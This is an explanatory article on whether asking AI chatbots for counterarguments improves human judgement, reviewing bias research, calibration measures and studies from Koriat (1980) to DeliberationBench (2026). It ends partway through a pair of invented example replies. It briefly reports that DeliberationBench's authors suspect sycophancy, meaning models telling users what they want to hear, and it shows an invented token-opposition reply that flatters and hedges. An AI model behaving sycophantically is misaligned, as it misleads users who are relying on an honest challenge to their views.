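# Whether Asking AI for Counterarguments Debiases the People Who Ask

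## What counts as debiasing, and how it is measured

Debiasing means reducing a systematic error in human judgement. Common advice for doing so is to look for reasons one might be wrong before settling on a belief or decision. Psychologists tested this advice, under the name "consider the opposite", long before chatbots existed. Chatbots have made it very easy to follow. A user can type a view into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, ask for the best case against it, and read several paragraphs of counterargument seconds later. Researchers have to test how reading them affects the user's judgement, and the answer depends a good deal on what they measure.

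In July 2026, Becca Caddy, a technology journalist who worries that people are too willing to hand their decisions to AI, asked ChatGPT to convince her that they should hand over more of them. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed* (2026), she describes its first arguments as predictable: people decide badly, and they already rely on doctors, financial advisers and GPS. She preferred a later question about whether the point of making decisions is to get the best outcome or to develop the person who makes them. When Caddy objected that companies with commercial interests build these systems, ChatGPT replied that human advisers have incentives too. She found much of this fair, then began to wonder why. She writes about technology through psychology and philosophy, and she was logged into an account that stored facts about her, so a philosophical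 question was the kind likely to persuade her. She still held her original view at the end.

Nobody could tell from this whether the exchange improved her judgement. She may have kept a sound belief after testing it fairly, or a biased one because she was never going to give it up. A switch to the other side would have been just as hard to interpret. She may have become less sure, but she didn't put a number on her confidence, and her question has no known correct answer.

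### The errors a counterargument might correct

Several different errors go under the name of bias, and an opposing argument need not help with all of them.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. The standard review, *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), emphasises how people seek and interpret evidence. For example, someone who thinks a vitamin cured their cold might ask a chatbot for studies showing that the vitamin works, but not for the trials in which it failed.

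A closely related bias is myside bias, the tendency to produce or credit more arguments for one's own side than for the other, as when a supporter of nuclear power can list six points in favour and only one against. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* distinguishes it from belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion affects people's reasoning whether or not they have taken a side. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, people who show a lot of myside bias on one topic don't tend to show a lot on another, but some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others. If so, it may be more useful to ask which beliefs need counterarguments than which people do.

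Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to shift toward the first figure or answer they encounter. A house seller who hears "400,000" from a neighbour will probably name a price closer to 400,000 than they otherwise would.

Overconfidence means being more confident than one's record justifies. In the human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), two people argued over a question about a story, and a judge then chose between two answers. When judges were at least 95% confident in their choice, they were right 88% of the time. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures something similar without asking for percentages. Participants guess how many questions they got right, and the researchers subtract the true number from their guess.

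Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a closed road. It can make a counterargument harmful, because a user who asks an AI to challenge a correct belief may then abandon that belief. Researchers on AI advice call this overreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

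### Accuracy, calibration, confidence and opinion

A study of counterarguments can report that people gave more right answers, that their confidence matched their accuracy better, that their confidence dropped, or that they changed their minds. Only the first two, gains in accuracy and calibration, count as debiasing, and researchers need to know the right answers to detect either. Changes in confidence and opinion are far easier to measure because researchers only have to ask people before and after. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

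Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of turn out to be true. A common way to score confidence against outcomes is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

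Now let someone answer ten questions and get seven right. The answers stay fixed, and only the confidence varies:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 7 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 7 | 0.21 |
| 50% on all ten | 7 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the seven right ones, 60% on the three wrong ones | 7 | 0.115 |

Losing confidence improves a person's score only if they were too confident to begin with. If counterarguments lower this person's confidence from 90% to 70%, the score improves, but if they lower it to 50%, the score is as bad as it was at the start. The score would improve far more if the person lost confidence only in the three wrong answers, which requires arguments that weaken wrong beliefs more than right ones. Someone who gets nine out of ten answers right at 90% confidence is already well calibrated and scores 0.09. A counterargument that lowers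 their confidence to 70% on every answer worsens that score to 0.13.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two widely used measures of how people change their minds after seeing an AI's answer. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, weight of advice measures how far people shift towards the AI's figure. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance.

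Neither measure shows whether people were right to move. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an example that is easiest to follow with nine yes-or-no decisions. The AI gets six of them right, and a person follows it six times and overrides it three times. If the overrides fall on the AI's three mistakes, the person gets all nine right (100%), but if they fall on three of its correct recommendations, the person gets only three right (33.3%). The person follows the AI at the same rate in both cases.

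### When switching raises accuracy

There is a simple test for whether a round of counterarguments made a group more accurate. Let A be the share of users who start out right. Some of them will read the opposing case and abandon the right answer, which is a harmful reversal; call that share h. Among the users who start out wrong, a share b will move to the right answer, which is a beneficial correction. The people who are right at the end are those who were right and stayed, plus those who were wrong and moved:

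final accuracy = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)b

Subtract the starting accuracy A and what remains is (1 − A)b − Ah, the corrections minus the reversals. Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − A)b is larger than Ah, or, rearranged,

b/h > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that a user was right to begin with. The more often users start out right, the more selective their switching has to be.

Suppose that 70% of users start out right, that 30% of those give way to the counterargument, and that 60% of the wrong users come round. Wrong users are then twice as likely to switch as right ones, which sounds like a critic worth having. For a hundred users:

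| | At the start | Keep their answer | Switch | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 70 | 49 | 21 | 49 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 61 | 39 | 67 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67% because, although users who start out wrong are twice as likely to switch as users who start out right, there are more than twice as many who start out right. For accuracy to rise, the wrong users would have to be more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to switch. That threshold would be 1 for a group that starts at 50% accuracy and 9 for a group that starts at 90%.

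The same two rates, h = 0.3 and b = 0.6, would have helped a weaker group. Users who start at 60% rise to 66%, while users who start at 90% fall to 69%. With these rates, every group ends up between 60% and 70%, wherever it began, and accuracy stays the same only for a group that starts at b/(b + h), here two thirds. People who know a subject well can presumably spot a bad argument about it, so the stronger group's h should be lower. Still, we can't assume that a pair of rates will have the same effect on accuracy for a different group of users or set of questions.

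Such an experiment needs a comparison group, since some people change their answers on a second look even if nobody argues with them. It also needs to report the rate of moves from right to wrong separately from the rate of moves from wrong to right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on claims about COVID-19, reports the two separately, so readers can apply the test to its results.

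Many studies of AI advice report the needed numbers under other names. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is correct. If the person was right, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. If the person was wrong, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping their answer is incorrect self-reliance. Two ratios summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong users who switch when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of right users who keep their answer when the AI is wrong. If an AI always argues against the user on a question with two possible answers, it is right exactly when the user is wrong, so relative AI reliance is b and relative self-reliance is 1 − h.

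That imaginary AI always takes the other side, so if 70% of users start out right, it is on the correct side only 30% of the time. Its disagreement is no evidence that a user is wrong, because it would have disagreed whatever the truth was. Only the content of its argument can be useful, by giving the user a fact they didn't know or pointing out a flaw they can check. People who treat a requested counterargument as a second opinion, and give it the weight they would give to a knowledgeable friend who happened to disagree, will switch far too often.

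### Switching too often, and switching in the wrong places

A group can lose accuracy because its members give in too readily or because they give in to the wrong arguments, and the remedies differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to distinguish these losses. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation rather than their own when the two differ. An AI that always opposes the user differs in every case, so the reliance level in the example above is the share of people who switched, 39%.

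They then compare actual people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, knows how reliable each tends to be in cases of that kind, and picks whichever has the better odds. The score of this ideal figure is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from choosing one source, the human or the AI, and sticking with it every time. In between sits a hobbled version of the ideal decision-maker, who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did but may choose on which cases. The gap between the benchmark and the hobbled version is the reliance loss, the price of following the AI too much or too little. What separates the hobbled version from the real people is the discrimination loss, the price of following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, so that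 different experiments share a scale.)

Suppose, generously, that an ideal reasoner could always tell from the arguments who was right. For the hundred users, the benchmark is then 100%, and the baseline is 70%, the score they would get by ignoring the chatbot. An ideal reasoner who had to switch 39 times, as the users did, would fix all 30 wrong answers, spoil 9 right ones, and end at 91%. The real users ended at 67%, so they lost 9 points by switching too often and 24 by switching in the wrong places. If they became warier of chatbots in general, and switched less often in both directions by the same proportion, they could get back to 70% at most. To exceed that, they would have to get better at telling good opposing arguments from bad ones.

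Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In the experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations to the advice did not observably improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it more than they should have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

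Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed another 2021 experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, that bears on anchoring. Participants estimated the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, while others gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who estimated first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance on the AI but were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it. Both experiments tested AI recommendations, and nobody had asked the AI to disagree, so the results are at most suggestive about counterarguments.

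The framework also corrects an unfairness in the term "harmful reversal". A user who holds a right answer on weak grounds and then meets a strong argument against it may be reasonable to switch, given what they had to go on, even though the new answer is wrong. The accuracy formula counts only outcomes, which makes it the right way to find out whether a practice works across many users but a poor way to grade any one of them. The framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people who give numerical estimates will often settle somewhere between their own figure and the AI's.

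### Questions without an answer key

These measures all require a known right answer, and many of the beliefs people would like to test don't have one. Forecasts can be given a Brier score once the outcome is known, but a question like Caddy's, or whether to have a wealth tax, will never have a known right answer. Researchers can still count the arguments a person can give for each side, or test what the person knows about the subject. Either may show that the person is better informed, but not that their conclusion has improved.

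One suggested standard comes from human deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials on a set of proposals. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then poll them again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether conversations with chatbots move people's opinions the same way as four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They argue that people can accept this comparison without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move, as long as they agree that the deliberative process is fair.

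*DeliberationBench* reports an experiment with 4,088 American participants and 65 policy proposals, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. Each participant talked to one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest, as a control group, talked about travel. The instructions, reproduced in the supplement, encouraged people to explore their own views and use the chatbot as a discussion partner, but did not require them to ask for counterarguments.

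On a scale from 0 to 10, participants who discussed policy moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. Their average shifts on the 65 proposals tended to follow those in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the political proposals, p = 0.01 for those about chatbots), but the travel group's did not. How persuasive a conversation feels is evidently a weak guide to how much it changes people's minds. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most measures, including how accurate and compelling it was, but the models differed little in their influence.

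Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations hardly changed it (+0.03). After those conversations, the overall spread of opinion widened slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes it less accurate, may be responsible, since a stranger with opposing politics is less likely to tell people what they want to hear. Their data do not establish this, but if they are right, it would be a reason to ask chatbots explicitly for opposition, which this experiment did not try.

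Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation has weaknesses as a standard. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The ideal behind the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant facts had changed. Because the comparison uses averages for each proposal, it can show that a group's views moved as they would have after deliberation, but it can't identify individuals who changed their views for bad reasons, so it yields nothing like h or b. A chatbot might also sometimes do better than the poll by supplying a fact that the briefing materials lacked, and it would then score worse despite being right. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences of that kind by hand, case by case.

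## How people fare when they think of the opposing reasons themselves

General-knowledge questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test whether opposing reasons make people more accurate or only less sure. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) did this in *Reasons for Confidence*. They suspected that people who feel sure of an answer have mostly thought of reasons it is right.

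### Writing reasons against one's own answer

The 73 volunteers in their first experiment had replied to an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions the volunteers simply chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For the next ten they began by writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. Only then did they choose. They came up with about three reasons per question. Koriat and colleagues dropped five people who had misused the probability scale or skipped it, and compared the two rounds for the other 68:

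| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Claiming to be 50% sure every time earns a Brier score of 0.25, and the volunteers did barely better than that in the first round. Overconfidence fell and the Brier score improved by statistically significant amounts, but the increase in right answers was not significant. The experiment establishes that calibration improved, and accuracy may have improved slightly.

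Koriat and colleagues also split the Brier score into parts, which helps answer the previous section's question of whether people lost confidence in all their answers or mainly in the wrong ones. Resolution, which measures how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but with so few answers per person this could have been chance. The gain in calibration was statistically significant and accounts for a little under half of the improvement in the total score.

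Their second experiment tested whether supporting or contradicting reasons had produced the effect. 200 people chose an answer, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, before giving a probability. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference to their calibration error (0.020 without it, 0.018 with it), presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason cut the error from 0.015 to 0.009. Both tasks required extra writing, so extra effort alone can't explain the result.

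The people who wrote one reason of each kind went from 0.012 to 0.006. Koriat and colleagues counted this as a failure because the drop was not significant, but it was as large as the drop among people who wrote only contradicting reasons, so the experiment is weak evidence that adding a supporting reason spoils the effect. The researchers noticed that in the group that wrote both kinds, the contradicting reasons were often afterthoughts that only qualified the supporting one. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, showed no improvement.

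People also had trouble thinking of opposing reasons. Of the 66 people told to write one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left those 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason they had listed for it (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). The researchers think that having to write contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. If so, a strong objection would lower a person's confidence by about as much as a weak one, and counterarguments may not weaken wrong beliefs more than correct ones.

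### Considering the opposite and trying to be fair

People have little invested in trivia such as where the Sabines lived, but they do care about capital punishment. In 1979, Charles Lord and two colleagues gave 48 Stanford undergraduates, some for the death penalty and some against it, summaries of two studies. One study appeared to show that the death penalty deters murder, and the other appeared to show that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and each side came away more extreme.

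Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the exercise with different instructions. Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, explains that the instructions tested two competing theories of confirmation bias. One is that people are biased because they want to be, in which case asking them to be fair should help. The other is that they want the truth but fail to imagine how things could be otherwise, in which case they need a method. Some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly, or as poorly, if its results had supported the other side.

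The appeal to fairness had no effect, and supporters and opponents rated the evidence just as lopsidedly as before. The people who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme.

Lord and colleagues' second experiment was about impressions of personality. Someone who has heard that a new colleague is outgoing may ask her about parties and never about quiet evenings, and so collect only evidence that she is outgoing. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that brought it to mind. This again corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

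These results concern even-handedness, and someone can weigh two studies even-handedly and still be wrong about deterrence. The instruction also had participants imagine the same study with the opposite result and check whether their opinion of its methods changed, whereas people usually ask a chatbot to argue the other side. The closest equivalent with a chatbot would be for the user to ask for a description of a study's methods without the findings, and judge the methods first.

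The effect has not always replicated, either. In a 2001 doctoral dissertation, Daniel Laughlin tested the instruction again on two topics. It had a statistically significant effect on views about technology in education, but not on views about capital punishment, the original topic.

### Why contrary reasons might work

The most detailed account comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they hear. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack call their explanation the selective accessibility model. Suppose you ask someone whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to the model, they test the possibility that the answer is 40,000 by recalling knowledge that fits, such as the price of a Mercedes or a BMW. When they give their own estimate a moment later, they base it on what comes to mind most easily, which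 is now expensive cars, so the estimate ends up too close to 40,000.

This would explain why the obvious remedies fail. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning about the anchor reduced its effect. A prize makes people try harder, but they still draw on a one-sided set of memories. Someone who has to say why 40,000 might be too high will start thinking of small, cheap cars, and those then affect the estimate too.

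A belief could work like an anchor. In 2009 Barbara O'Brien gave students the first half of a police file that pointed weakly towards one man. Some of them then named their suspect and gave reasons. After reading the second half, which raised serious doubts about the man's guilt, these students remembered the facts as more incriminating than students who had not named a suspect, and proposed more lines of investigation aimed at him. In a follow-up, other students also had to explain why their first hypothesis might be wrong, and they were no more biased than people who had never named anyone. A user who types out a belief and the reasons for it before asking for objections is much like the students who named a suspect and only gave reasons for their choice. Typing it out may therefore add to the bias that the objections need to undo.

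*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested the model on 60 mechanics and car dealers. An experimenter visited them one at a time with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and a story that his girlfriend had dented it and he wondered whether it was worth fixing. He told half of them he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half 5,000. He asked each expert whether that was too high or too low, and then what they thought the car was worth. Before asking for the estimate, he told half of the experts that a friend thought the figure was too high (or too low), and asked what they would say against the figure.

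| Average estimate, in marks | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated straight away | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the figure first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the figure closed two thirds of the gap, though with only 15 experts in each group the size of that reduction is uncertain. The experts who argued had also just heard that a friend disagreed with the price, which might have moved them even if they had thought of no reasons themselves. Among those who heard 5,000, experts who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates, as the model predicts, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). Among those who heard 2,800, there was no clear relation. They gave only 1.33 arguments each on average, compared with 2.67 for the high figure, probably because 2,800 seemed reasonable to them.

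Whether the experts became more accurate depends on which value of the car is used for comparison. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 if a customer bought it from one. Thinking of opposing reasons brought both groups' averages closer to 3,300, but it moved the average of the experts who had heard the high figure further from 4,500, from 937 marks too low to 1,370 too low. The gap between the two groups is a good measure of how much the anchor influenced people, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a more accurate valuation.

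In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, figures that the researchers described as random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Students' estimates moved in the direction of their own arguments, whichever figure they had seen. With about ten students per group, a difference between the effects of the two figures would have been hard to detect. Still, the results suggest that contrary reasons offset a bias in the opposite direction, but can make a sound judgement less accurate when there is no such bias. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a footnote that people who wrongly believe something has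 influenced them may spoil an accurate estimate by correcting for it.

### When the alternative is not the opposite

Many beliefs have more than one plausible alternative. A shopkeeper who blames falling sales on high prices could consider the opposite, that the prices are fine, or another explanation, such as a new competitor nearby or a broken website. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether people need to consider the opposite to reduce their bias, or whether any plausible alternative is enough.

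Hirt and Markman had students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of how much risk he liked to take. They had balanced the answers so that the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-taking might make someone a better firefighter, others why it might make someone a worse one, and others why it might be irrelevant. Another group explained one of these possibilities and then a second. Finally, all of these students and a control group that had explained nothing rated their own beliefs about the relationship on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. The analysis covers 307 students.

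| What the students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 8.24 |
| Risk-taking makes them worse | 5.87 |
| Risk-taking is irrelevant | 8.10 |
| Risk-taking makes them better | 10.12 |
| Any two of the three, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Explaining a hypothetical relationship made students believe in it. Explaining a second one removed the effect, and it made no detectable difference whether the second was the opposite of the first. The students weren't just averaging the two. Averaging would have put those who explained "worse" and "irrelevant" near 7.0, and those who explained "better" and "irrelevant" near 9.1, but all of these groups finished between 8.2 and 8.6. They were also as confident as everyone else, so they hadn't just decided that they didn't know.

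Hirt and Markman conclude that giving a second explanation shows people that the matter is less predictable than they thought, and that they then consider other possibilities by themselves. When students who had explained two relationships justified their ratings, they were as likely to mention one they had not explained as one they had. But they mentioned no more possibilities than the control group did (1.58 on average, against 1.55). The second explanation seems to have made them think as broadly as usual again, after the first had narrowed their thinking. Their opinions also returned to normal, but still leaned towards risk-taking, which the files did not support. The question was about their own beliefs, so they may have had good reasons from outside the files, but the exercise clearly removed only the bias that the experimenters had introduced.

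For somebody using a chatbot, this suggests that "argue that I'm wrong" is an unnecessarily narrow request when a question has several possible answers. It invites the opposite of the belief, which may do little good if it is far-fetched, because Hirt and Markman found in a third study that whether an alternative debiased people depended on how plausible they thought it was. Asking "What else could explain this?" leaves room for the competitor and the broken website. Their experiments show that an alternative need not be the opposite to work, but they don't show that the wider request is better. Research on hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew all along how it would turn out, offers some support for the wider request. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in a review that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce this bias.

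### When people have to find ten reasons

If contrary reasons help, more of them should help more. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found the reverse. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, with half hearing that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas. They then listed either two or ten ways in which the war might have gone differently. In one of the two experiments, with 79 students, they went on to say how likely they would have thought the actual result if nobody had told them about it:

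| | Probability given to the reported result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48.3% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew it, listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Knew it, tried to list ten | 68.0% |

Knowing the result made it seem about ten percentage points more likely, the usual hindsight bias. Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the bias. In the other experiment, with 56 students, those who had tried to list ten put the losing side's chance of having won at 24%, compared with 45% among those who had listed two.

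Sanna and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people are influenced by how easily alternatives come to mind, as well as by the alternatives themselves. People asked for ten alternatives came up with about seven in one experiment and nine in the other. Their median rating of the task's difficulty was 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3 among people asked for two. They seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways the war could have ended, and so that it was bound to end as it did.

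Two related papers fit the explanation. In *Accessibility Experiences and the Hindsight Bias*, considering alternatives backfired for people who contracted their brow muscles while doing it, as one does when concentrating hard, just as it did for people who had to list many alternatives. For *Debiasing the Hindsight Bias*, researchers asked people to think of either four or twelve other endings to a real event, which was the US presidential election of 2000 or a match between college football teams. People who had to find twelve became more biased, unless they blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance of the subject. Then the results leaned the other way.

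The problem is probably having to fill a quota, rather than the number of reasons itself. Koriat and colleagues asked volunteers for every reason they could think of, and calibration improved. Those volunteers could stop when they ran out of reasons, and so could Mussweiler's mechanics. Sanna's students had a quota, so they could see how far short they were falling.

Listing two alternatives did not increase hindsight bias and may have reduced it a little, but the drop from 58.2% to 54.3% was not significant. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that listing two alternatives reduces the bias, but the result doesn't establish that, or that two is the best number to list.

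### If a chatbot supplies the ten reasons

A chatbot can list ten objections to almost any belief in seconds, so the user doesn't have to struggle to think of them. If that struggle causes the backfire, reading the chatbot's list should avoid it. This, like most of what follows, is an inference from experiments in which all the participants wrote their own thoughts.

Having a chatbot supply the objections removes the difficulty of thinking of them, but probably creates a different problem. Difficulty misled Sanna's students, but it is sometimes useful evidence. A doctor who tries hard to think of another diagnosis and can't has some reason to trust the first one, because doctors know many diagnoses. A user can't draw a similar conclusion from the length of a chatbot's list, or from the fact that the chatbot disagrees. A user who is impressed by ten objections makes the students' mistake in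 reverse, taking the ease with which the chatbot produced them as a sign that the other side has a strong case. This user may give up a true belief, whereas the students became too attached to what they already thought. Asking for only the two strongest objections would at least remove the temptation to count them.

Reasons supplied by someone else may also debias people less than reasons they think of themselves. Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people who came up with their own alternative hypotheses were less overconfident than people who were given the same hypotheses to evaluate. The second group got its hypotheses from an experimenter rather than an AI. A later section covers experiments that compare writing the opposing case with reading one written by an AI.

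A list of objections from an outside source could help in another way. People who could not think of opposing reasons were not misled by the difficulty when they blamed it on their own lack of knowledge. A few sound objections they had never thought of would be fairly direct evidence that lack of knowledge was the cause.

### Larger tests, and judgements about real life

Most of the experiments so far had fewer than 100 participants, almost all of them students. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger one online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. They studied anchoring, which *Overlap of Accessible Information Undermines the Anchoring Effect* describes as robust, citing a 2014 replication project by Klein and colleagues. The participants read two invented scenarios, each with a high or a low anchor. In one they set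 the maximum number of days staff could take to answer a citizen's email, and in the other they rated an employee's performance out of 100. Half of them first had to give two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low. The researchers chose two after informal trials in which people usually found the third reason harder.

| | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer, no reasons | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
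| Days to answer, two reasons | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

All four shifts were significant and away from the anchor. Giving two reasons closed 31% of the gap for the emails and 47% for the ratings, so most of the anchor's effect remained. The objection about the friend in the car study also applies here. Asking participants to explain why the anchor was too high, for example, tells them that it was, and some may have taken the hint. The invented employee had no true level of performance, so there is no way to tell whether the ratings became more accurate.

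In an exploratory analysis, Nagtegaal and colleagues found that managers did not significantly adjust in response to the reasons when the email anchor was high, and neither did ordinary employees when the performance anchor was low. They advise caution about these subgroups and recommend trying the method in real workplaces next.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. In 62, researchers changed how a choice was laid out, in 32 they tried to change how people think, and in 6 they did both. The thinking strategy they taught most often was generating counterarguments. But of the 32 experiments on thinking, 23 took place in laboratories and only 5 in the field, with an average of 232 participants. None of the 100 compared the two approaches directly, so a manager can't learn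 from the review whether to ask staff for objections or redesign the form they fill in. The review covered only journals with above-average influence, and because positive results are more likely to be published, it may overstate how well the approaches work.

People's predictions about their own lives can eventually be checked against what happens, and the evidence from these predictions is mixed. Stephen Hoch reported in 1985 that business students predicted their job offers and starting salaries much more accurately if they listed reasons why their hopes might not come true. In a 2000 study by Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, similar prompts reduced people's optimism about what others would do but not about what they would do themselves.

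Legal disputes show the same contrast. In 1997 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff had 98 business students negotiate, in pairs, over a real motorcycle accident case in which the plaintiff had claimed $100,000. Each student predicted what the judge had awarded. Without help, the two sides' predictions were on average more than $20,000 apart, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, both students had first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions were less than $5,000 apart, and only 4% failed to settle. (The instructions also explained the bias to them, and warned that disputants who hold out for too much often end up in court, so the list can't take all the credit.)

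Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues then tried something similar with 481 practising trial lawyers and their actual cases. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case and estimated the chance of achieving it. Half of them listed reasons they might fail before giving the estimate, and the other half did so afterwards. Once the cases were over, the estimates of the lawyers who had listed reasons first were not significantly more accurate than the others'. The researchers suggest that people with a real stake in the outcome are harder to debias. Lawyers may also gain less from the exercise because they already anticipate the other side's arguments as part of their job.

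## Whether models write strong opposing arguments or token ones

Most people know the other side's arguments less well than trial lawyers do, so when they ask a chatbot for counterarguments, they depend heavily on the quality of its reply. A steelman is the strongest fair version of a position, one that its informed holders would accept as theirs. Token opposition is weak, generic or hedged, so it satisfies the request without testing the user's belief.

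### Five tests for an opposing argument

Suppose someone has £10,000 in savings and a mortgage fixed at 2%. They think they should use the savings to pay down the mortgage because the return is guaranteed, and they ask a chatbot for the case against. The two replies below are invented examples.

*Illustration of token opposition:*

> Paying down debt is a great goal! That said, some people prefer to invest, since markets can offer higher returns over the long run. Of course, investing carries risk, and everyone's circumstances are different. The right choice depends on your priorities.

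*Illustration of a steelman:*

> The return is guaranteed, but so is the interest on an insured savings account. If you can get 4%, your £10,000 earns £400 in a year, while paying down the mortgage saves you £200. You can also withdraw savings if you lose your job, whereas your lender may not give an overpayment back.

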